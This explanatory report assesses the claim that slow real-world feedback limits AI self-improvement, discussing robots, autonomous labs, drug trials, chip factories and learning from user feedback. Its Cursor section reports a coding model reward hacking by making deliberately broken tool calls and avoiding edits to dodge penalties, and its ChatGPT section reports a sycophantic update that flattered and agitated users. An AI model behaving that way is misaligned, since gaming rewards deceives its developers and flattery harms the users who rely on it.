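# Real-world time as a limit on AI that learns from experience

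## What is the claim that real-world time slows AI self-improvement?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, get most of their abilities from learning to predict human writing and then from people grading their answers. Some researchers expect the next large gains to come from AI systems that act, observe the results and learn from them. Physical actions take time, though, and their consequences can take much longer to appear. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that this delay may slow how quickly AI improves itself, and they listed the slowdown among the safety benefits of their approach. This report calls their suggestion the brake claim.

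### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how things turned out. For example, a robot arm learning to pick up a cup at first reaches more or less at random. A camera checks whether the cup has left the table, and the reward is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. After each try, a learning program adjusts the arm's controls to make movements that led to a 1 more likely. Nobody shows the arm how to hold a cup. After enough tries it grasps reliably, perhaps with a grip that no person would have picked.

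In an invented example, the arm and cup take nine seconds to move and settle on each try, and the computer takes one more to work out the adjustment. If the arm needs 100,000 tries, that takes a million seconds, or just under twelve days. With an infinitely fast computer, it would still take 900,000 seconds, or more than ten days. Better chips barely shorten the wait because nearly all of it is wall-clock time (time as it passes in the world, as opposed to steps of computation).

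The feedback delay is the wall-clock time between an action and the observation that shows whether it worked. It is a few seconds for the cup and far longer for a medicine. A serial round is one cycle of acting, observing and updating that the learner has to finish before it can plan the next one. Each round includes the feedback delay, so a longer delay makes the round longer.

In experiential learning, an agent (a program that takes actions towards a goal) learns from data it produces by acting and observing, rather than from data that people made. This is a broader idea than reinforcement learning, but Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning loosely enough to cover most of it. Their definition lets the agent adapt "by any means", including by adjusting to feedback within its current task without changing its neural network. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries something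 else would count.

A robot arm that learns to grasp gets better at grasping, but not at learning. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that improves it, so gains can lead to further gains. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly overtake human intelligence. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic reports that handing development work to AI already speeds up that work, but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

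### What Silver and Sutton propose

Both men are reinforcement-learning researchers. Silver is best known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Their paper is a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, which MIT Press had not yet published when Crouse (2025) covered the paper in April 2025 in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. Each has since set out to build the kind of system he has in mind. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power.

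Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. They also argue that human data can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because nobody has written them down yet. In their thought experiment, an AI trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on that of 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on that of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got from each stage to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating on the results. Silver and Sutton think an AI that never does the same will be stuck repeating what people already believe.

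So they want agents that work differently from chatbots. A chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. An experiential agent would have a "stream", one continuous run of actions and observations that lasts for months or years, and would carry forward what it learns. (In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he says all learning is continual.) The agent would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. It would plan by predicting how its actions will affect the world, possibly using a learned model called a world model.

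Its rewards would also come from the world. At present, an expert often scores an AI's answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", and they think it limits the AI to what the expert can recognise. They would rather reward a health assistant for changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor for exam results, and a climate agent for measured carbon dioxide.

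This swap introduces the delay. An expert can grade a piece of health advice in a minute, but a resting heart rate may take weeks to respond to it, and carbon dioxide levels take far longer to change. Learning from outcomes is supposed to lift AI past human judgement, but it also means waiting for those outcomes. The claim that real-world time slows self-improvement therefore follows from the proposal's own method, even though it takes up only a few lines near the end of the paper.

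### The brake passage

Those lines come from a discussion of consequences, in which Silver and Sutton list the risks of experiential learning, accept that some concern safety, and then offer three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Second, a mistaken reward can often be corrected gradually. Third, advances "relying on physical experience" are limited by the time it takes to act in the world and observe the results. Even if an AI helped to design a new drug, the drug would still need real-world trials, which can't be completed overnight. They conclude that this "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement."

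The claim is carefully qualified, and people who repeat it could easily drop the qualifications. The first sentence states firmly that time "inherently" constrains physical learning, but the last is hedged twice, with "may" and "potential". The passage also moves from advances that depend on physical experience to AI self-improvement, without establishing how far the second depends on the first. An AI system can also improve through experience that isn't physical, such as writing code, running it and reading the output.

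The drug example doesn't show that real-world time slows AI self-improvement. AI might produce a drug, but the drug isn't part of AI, so a company can keep training better models while it waits years for trial results. Hardware would have been a better example, because AI systems run on chips and someone has to build and test each new design. Silver and Sutton mention hardware design elsewhere, as one of the fields where agents will run their own experiments, but they don't connect it to the claim that real-world time slows self-improvement.

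They also leave "self-improvement" undefined. It could mean an agent getting better at its job through practice, as the robot arm does, or it could mean recursive self-improvement. Slow physical feedback plainly limits the first kind when the job is physical. How much it limits the second depends on how much of the work of improving AI has to be done in the physical world.

The passage gives no figure for the slowdown or for the speed of progress without it. Even if the claim is right, progress could be slower than it would be with instant feedback and still much faster than anything people are used to. Because the brake is "natural", no government has to impose or enforce it, which is a real attraction. But nobody maintains it either, and engineers have strong commercial reasons to weaken it.

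Silver and Sutton don't expect slow progress overall. Shortly before the brake passage, they predict that agents which run their own experiments will deliver new materials, drugs and technologies "at an unprecedented pace". The brake passage then uses drugs as its example of something that can't be rushed. Both statements can be true, because the brake passage concerns only the wait for any one result, not the number of results per year. If AI helps researchers find ten promising compounds in the time they used to need for one, and they test all ten side by side, then ten times as many drugs may reach patients each year even though each trial takes as long as before.

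Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that an agent working alone for long stretches towards a distant goal gives people, by default, "fewer opportunities" to step in. People read each reply from a chatbot, but not each of the thousands of steps an agent may take over a month. Silver and Sutton add that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. So the approach that is meant to give people time also makes that time harder to use, and the paper does not weigh these effects against each other.

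### Kelly's "thinkism"

The argument is older than the current interest in experiential learning. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a bolder version of it in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human AI will build still smarter AI and so cause technological change too fast for anyone to foresee. Kelly quotes a scenario from believers in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days after that, a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines.

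Kelly replies that not much will happen the day after such an AI appears. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and he has two objections to it. The first is that thinking can't supply missing information. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking hard, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts and someone has to run experiments to find them. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

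Kelly also argues that experiments on living things are slow. They take what he calls "calendar time", meaning years, months, or at least days, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate however intelligent the observer is. Even if a fast computer simulated the cell, he argues, people would still have to check the simulation against real cells, and the checking could go only as fast as the real cells do.

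Kelly had in mind an AI that only thinks. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, his restatement of the argument, people supply much of what intelligence lacks, such as imagination and perseverance. Silver and Sutton's agents would collect the missing data themselves by operating laboratory equipment and learning from the results. That answers Kelly's first complaint, about information, but not his second, about calendar time.

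Kelly's conclusion, "you can relax", goes well beyond his evidence. He grants that a very capable AI would speed up science, and he hopes it will do so significantly. He argues only against an overnight transformation. A transformation over five or ten years would fit everything he says about cells and colliders, and it would still worry most people. His examples also have the same weakness as the drug trial. People would like AI to solve cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion, but an AI does not have to solve any of them to become a better AI.

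### The argument in five steps

Neither Kelly nor Silver and Sutton set their reasoning out in full. Laid end to end, it runs like this:

1. **AI needs real experience to become much more capable.** Existing human data, and thinking about that data, will not take it far enough. This would be wrong if the records people already have contain a great deal that nobody has yet drawn out of them.
2. **That experience is slow to arrive.** It is for a drug trial. It isn't for a program that runs in a second, or for the proof-checking software from which Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof learned.
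3. **Nothing can replace the slow experience or compress it.** Many robots could practise at once, a simulator could stand in for the world, or a better algorithm could learn the same skill from fewer tries. Silver and Sutton themselves would let a materials simulator supply part of the reward for an agent that looks for stronger materials. On the other hand, they point out that the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which learned in simulation, never made the jump to open-ended problems in the real world.
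4. **So AI self-improvement is slow.** For this to follow, self-improvement has to depend on the slow kind of experience. The first three steps could all be true of medicine and robotics while AI research raced ahead on software alone.
5. **So people have time to notice mistakes and correct them.** Silver and Sutton never state this step, but it is the natural reason for listing a brake under safety benefits. It requires that someone is watching, that the fault shows up before it does serious harm, and that whoever finds it has the power to act.

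Each step can fail even if the others hold. Someone could accept the first four and reject the fifth, arguing that a slow process nobody understands is no easier to correct than a fast one. Silver's own plans somewhat weaken the third step. In the interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says that developing the technology in simulations will help with safety, because people can see there how an agent behaves towards others. That may well be right, but this safety benefit is different from the one that comes from real-world delays, which agents avoid to the extent that they learn in simulation.

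The whole argument is also less likely to be true than any single step in it. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are, should give the whole argument about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and each step is probably true in some fields and false in others. The second step holds for biology but not for most software, so real-world time could slow AI a lot in one field and not at all in another. Showing that a step is false also wouldn't show that progress will be fast, since shortages of chips, money or electricity could slow AI down even if physical experience didn't matter.

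## How long does physical experience take?

Physical feedback can take seconds or decades, depending on the question. The argument that real-world time slows AI that learns from experience is strongest where the waits come one after another, because what to try next depends on the last result.

### Robots

A grasp takes a few seconds, but a person or machine then has to put the cup back. If that adds 20 seconds to each ten-second try, the hypothetical robot arm from earlier needs almost five weeks for its 100,000 tries instead of twelve days. Its gripper may also wear out before then.

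*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that improve through their own trials and compares them with software agents that rewrite their own code. A software agent can check a new version by running tests, and if the version fails, it can usually go back to a saved copy. Engineers can restore a robot's software too, but they can't undo physical damage, such as a crushed cup. It is also harder to check whether a robot has succeeded, because a sensor may register a firm grip when the cup is about to slip. If the robot learns from that false success, it will practise the mistake. Grippers also wear and cameras go out of alignment, so a trial in March isn't quite comparable with one in January. Each trial uses up robot time, supervision and hardware, so a change to the robot's training has to improve its performance within a few trials.

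Even so, a robot can learn a narrow skill in an afternoon. Luo and colleagues describe ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents revise a robot's training software and test their changes on the robot. One agent with one robot took about five hours to reach the target on a pushing task and more than an hour and a half on a pin-insertion task. A fleet of robots was faster. This is slow compared with software, but a wait of a few hours won't hold AI back for long.

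The risk of damage can limit learning more than time does. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports on a panel where the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad discussed the people who steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A reinforcement-learning system could in principle learn their job by trial and error, but one error could melt the beam pipe, so a beginner would get almost no tries on the real machine, however quick each one was. Silver, who was on the same panel, agreed that the method belongs where mistakes are small.

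### Laboratory experiments

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 direct experiments at a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes, and a program rejected any that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots mixed and incubated the rest, and an instrument measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and wrote the next batch. Each plastic plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each so that a single mixing error wouldn't distort the results.

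The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous best of $698.

Most mixtures incubated for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had gone into the incubator together, six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, less than 3 percent of the six months. People spent much of the remaining time adjusting solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, switching to a different DNA template, improving the bacterial extract, and loading and unloading the machines. Some of this work can't be rushed, because bacteria take time to grow. But the last three rounds took two months, against four months for the first three, so the laboratory was already getting faster. Incubation sets a minimum of about a day per round, or less for some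 plates that the laboratory shook and incubated for only six hours.

The study doesn't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5 learning from its own experiments. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the researchers had given the model internet access and a rival group's paper with the previous best recipe. They had also just improved the DNA and the extract. When they tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a standard gel.

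OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, and that autonomous laboratories are "built to remove that constraint." These laboratories can remove much of the handling and the waiting for staff, but the protein still forms at the speed of the reaction. Many experiments also need much longer than a day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing cells or waiting for chemical reactions typically takes days or sometimes weeks, and that animal experiments take months or more. Robots can't yet run most of these experiments. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with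 animals is much harder to automate.

### Drug trials

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes it harder and harder to breathe. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* describes how one of the company's AI systems picked a protein to block, called TNIK, and another designed a molecule to block it. By Insilico's account, AI shortened the stage between choosing the protein and choosing the molecule to about 18 months, from the usual several years.

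After that, patients had to take the drug. The Phase 2 trial, a first test of whether the drug works, began in 2023 and measured the effect after 12 weeks (GEN, *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II*). Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could blow out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could blow out 20.3 millilitres less. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the larger Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and treated the first patient on 9 September. About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

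That adds up to six or seven years from the start of Phase 2 to approval. If AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, this period would have started sooner but lasted just as long. The drug could still fail. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, on what it will mean "if we outperform the standard of care", which the company has to run the trial to find out.

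But as in the protein laboratory, biology accounts for only part of the wait. The treatment periods in the two trials add up to only 64 weeks. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients, waiting for the last of them to finish, analysing results and getting permission to continue. Companies can shorten some of this. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped a further mid-stage trial in China and went straight to Phase 3. The company saved time by starting Phase 3 with less evidence, without any change in how fast patients' lungs responded. AI may also help with recruitment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes software that searches health records for suitable patients.

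Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect needs less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in about two. If AI designs much more effective drugs, trials could get shorter. This won't help as much when a disease progresses slowly. Ageing takes decades, and Amodei concedes that scientists could double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it for a long time.

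### What more intelligence can't hurry

Amodei uses these delays to make a general argument about what would hold back even very capable AI. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that a project with plenty of intelligence will still run short of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

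The first limit he lists is the "speed of the outside world". Cells, animals, hardware and people all respond at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last. A major project, such as a cure for cancer, may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The other limits he lists are missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

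The minimum duration is roughly the number of serial rounds multiplied by the time each round takes. For example, if a project needed ten rounds of animal experiments at four months each, it would take at least 40 months, even if an AI analysed every result instantly. An AI that chose its experiments well might need only four rounds, cutting the total to 16 months. It might also replace the animals with a test on cells in a dish that takes two weeks per round, cutting the total to eight weeks. Amodei expects both kinds of improvement. He thinks the outside world will limit AI heavily at first, and that AI will find more and more ways around those limits.

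He estimates that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and hardware take time and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times. Physical delays therefore limit the acceleration he forecasts, but it is still roughly tenfold.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and the tenfold figure depends on his judgement that a few important discoveries could have come much earlier. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is decent evidence that better thinking could have saved years in that case, but weaker evidence that the next hundred discoveries are equally ready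 to be found. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws will get in the way more than Amodei allows.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Some scientists seem to have already run into this limit. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spend on more research. But Hall reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

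This is what we would expect if the brake claim were right, with AI speeding up the thinking and more ideas waiting to be tested in the laboratory. But it doesn't show that science has slowed down. A laboratory could be running more experiments than ever, and choosing better ideas to test, while its list of ideas grows even faster. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

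Some of the new work is checking what the AI has produced. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. How long checking takes depends on the field. Codreanu points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to check what it does. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that AI will speed up different fields by different amounts, depending on how far each can remove the delay in checking. Mathematics and theoretical computer science stand to gain much more than other fields because software can check many of their results.

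### Robots that improve how they learn

Luo and colleagues examine one place where physical delays could also slow AI that improves itself. They separate a robot's skill from the method that teaches it. Adding a corrected grasp to the training data improves the robot's skill, but the rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct is part of the teaching method. They call whoever or whatever changes that rule the "improver", which could be an engineer or an AI system. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver itself to get better.

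An AI improver would learn from a record of its past changes and whether robots learned better after each one. This record grows slowly because testing a change to the training procedure means training a robot with it and then measuring how well the robot performs. If that takes five hours, as the pushing task did in ENPIRE, one robot can be used to test fewer than five changes a day. By comparison, an arm that tries a grasp every ten seconds produces 8,640 results a day. The record can also go out of date before it gets long, because a new gripper or camera may make old fixes useless.

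Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment to test whether recursion is happening. In the first round, an improver that has learned from its record must handle new failures better than it did before. In the second, the improver uses the record to revise itself, and the revised version must beat both its predecessor and a version revised without the record. The experiment measures an improver by how much robots learn from the training procedures it produces.

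This comparison involves four versions of the improver, and researchers would have to train at least one robot for each. At five hours per robot, that would take 20 hours. Running the comparison ten times to rule out luck would take 200 hours, or more than eight days on a single robot, plus the time to build up the record. These figures are only illustrative, and harder tasks would take longer.

None of the physical studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed has isolated a gain due to recursion. Some of the systems change the improver's knowledge or tools, but the experiments lack the comparisons that would show whether this made the next improvement better. So the evidence doesn't rule recursion out. If a basic test would take only days or weeks of robot time, slow hardware is probably not the only reason nobody has a clear result.

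### Chip factories and data centres

Most AI systems don't have a robot body, but the time it takes to make chips can still delay them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, a new advanced chip typically takes three months or more to manufacture. If an AI system designs a better chip and the first samples have a fault, the engineers have to correct the design and wait for new samples.

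Data centres are quicker to build. Elon Musk's company xAI reported that it got the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building. Large new sites often take a year or more, partly because they need a power supply.

If AI progress needed a new chip factory at every step, each step would take years.

The time it takes to build factories and data centres limits how quickly the supply of computing power can respond to a sudden advance in AI, but it doesn't force everyone to stop and wait. Companies order these facilities long in advance, so new ones keep opening while others are still under construction. Computing power can therefore grow every month even if each factory takes three years to build. AI developers can also improve their software on the chips they already have.

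### Slower results or slower AI?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of the best-known arguments that the physical world will hold AI back, but he separates what AI achieves in the world from how fast AI itself improves. In a footnote, he writes that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI. He expects AI to "continue to get smarter quickly" while other factors eventually limit its effects.

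In another footnote, he says that the physical world will limit the speed of AI's learning too, which seems to contradict the first. The two are consistent if the second applies only to learning that needs physical feedback. For example, an AI can't learn how a new drug affects people until people have taken it, but it can learn to write better training software without waiting for biological experiments.

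Evidence on how scientists use AI suggests the same split. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks that AI is least able to do, which include most physical ones. In the study's model, AI's present abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical stage would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The study presents these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Still, much of AI research is computer science, one of the fields that slow physical processes limit least.

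Suppose a company's AI proposes a new lung drug and a new way to train AI models on the same day. The company might test the training method within a week and use it in its next model, while the drug could take until the 2030s to reach patients. The physical world would then delay the drug but barely delay more capable AI, which is close to the opposite of what people would want from a safety brake.

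## How quickly can agents learn from people and institutions?

An AI that teaches, gives advice or writes software has to learn what works for people. Some of the evidence arrives within seconds, when a user clicks, rates an answer or accepts code. But a student may not sit the exam until the following summer, and a government may need years to find out what a tax change did.

### Fast and slow signals

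Silver and Sutton would reward an AI language tutor for its students' exam results. Suppose the tutor has 1,000 students, who take a lesson every day, rate it out of five, and sit an exam after 200 days. By the day of the exam, the tutor has 200,000 ratings. If its developers update it on the ratings every night, it will go through 200 rounds of learning what students enjoy before it gets any exam results to learn what helps them pass.

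Ratings and exam results will often agree, since a student who can't follow an explanation will probably dislike the lesson and learn little from it. But students may prefer praise and easy exercises to the harder practice that would raise their marks. Training on ratings alone would then lead the tutor to give more praise and easier exercises, and the ratings would not reveal the harm. Faster updates would make this worse, because the tutor would change more before the exam results came in.

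Fast signals save developers time and, more importantly, make it easier to tell which of an agent's actions helped. A rating applies to one lesson, whereas an exam mark reflects 200 lessons, along with the student's school, sleep and nerves, so it is hard to tell from the mark which lessons helped. Changes in health are similarly hard to trace to particular actions. Trust can be even harder to measure, because a user may give good ratings for months before finding out that the advice was wrong.

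The tutor's developers could avoid waiting for exam results in every round of learning by using weekly quizzes meant to predict those results. They would still have to wait for one group of students to take both the quizzes and the exam to find out how well the quizzes predict results. They would also have to keep checking quiz scores against exam results, because a tutor trained to raise quiz scores might teach students little beyond how to pass quizzes.

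### Cursor's five-hour updates

In programming, people give feedback quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains its model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond to it, and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and tests whether the new version has got worse at anything important. If it hasn't, Cursor releases it and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

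Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training rather than an older one that made different mistakes. Each round still needs a lot of feedback because users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality. Cursor gets enough by combining billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from its many users.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds produced them, so it's unclear how much a single five-hour round improves the model.

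Cursor describes two unwanted behaviors that Composer learned from its rewards. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call on a difficult task let the model avoid a bad score. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose and did so until Cursor started counting them as failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply before Cursor changed the reward.

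This behaviour is called reward hacking, which means that the model earns a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to do undetected with real users, because they have work to do and will object. That seems right for faults that annoy people quickly. But Cursor's staff caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and had to work out which part of the reward had caused them. A security flaw in an edit could also go unnoticed in a user's code for a year, long after Composer had received its reward.

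Cursor also expects feedback from its users to arrive more slowly. Users now typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but as agents become more capable and take on longer jobs, users may check on them only every few hours or less often. The feedback should then be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version,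 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, but it doesn't estimate how much the ratings contributed.

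OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check, because users' preference for flattery would improve the trial results just as it had improved the ratings used in training. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

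In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This is sensible, but it brings back the delay. OpenAI has to wait three months to find out whether people are still satisfied after three months. It could try to predict the answer from their behaviour in the first week, but it would still have to wait to check those predictions. Long-term satisfaction can also be misleading, since some people might be happy for years with a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

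The company found and reversed this fault within five days, partly because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and flattery is easy to spot in a single conversation. Gradual harms, such as a user coming to depend on a chatbot, are harder to see. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that most observers were surprised by "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during long exchanges with a chatbot. If OpenAI had been updating its model as often as Cursor does, it could have released about ten more versions between Friday and Sunday, all trained on the same misleading ratings.

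### Why institutions slow learning down

Cursor and OpenAI could change their models whenever they liked, but an AI developer has much less freedom in a hospital or on a public road. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but they expect companies to be slow to turn those methods into useful products, and people and organisations to be slow to change how they work.

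One reason is safety. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulations meant to prevent them, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes can cause serious harm.

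Safety also slows the learning itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed companies to collect better data, but the process took more than two decades. Companies couldn't put large numbers of untrained cars on the road and let them learn by crashing, so the cars had to become safer before companies could collect data on a larger scale.

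Other delays come from how organisations work. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to learn by experiment how to rearrange their buildings and staff around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company. Privacy rules may stop developers from pooling what it learns at different companies.

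Their argument is strongest for knowledge about society, which can require experiments on people. They think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't. Even with permission, some experiments would be slow. A central bank that changes interest rates may wait more than a year to see the full effect on prices, and it can't rerun that year with a different rate.

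The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, rather than the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures tend to include routine uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

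Wide use alone wouldn't be enough for an AI to learn from the results of its advice. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT may never go back to report what happened to the patient. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI able to learn more from less data could extract social knowledge from ChatGPT's conversations, which numbered a few hundred million a day in 2025. This is plausible, since some users do return and describe how things turned out. If an AI could connect those reports with its earlier advice, it would have evidence on a scale that no social scientist has had, though it would still have to wait for each outcome to happen.

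The group's better reply is that AI companies are the adopters that matter most for self-improvement. They face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can apply it to their own research without persuading a hospital to adopt it or rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't really conflict with this. It concerns AI's effects on society, so they write that it applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". It therefore gives little support to the claim that real-world time slows AI self-improvement.

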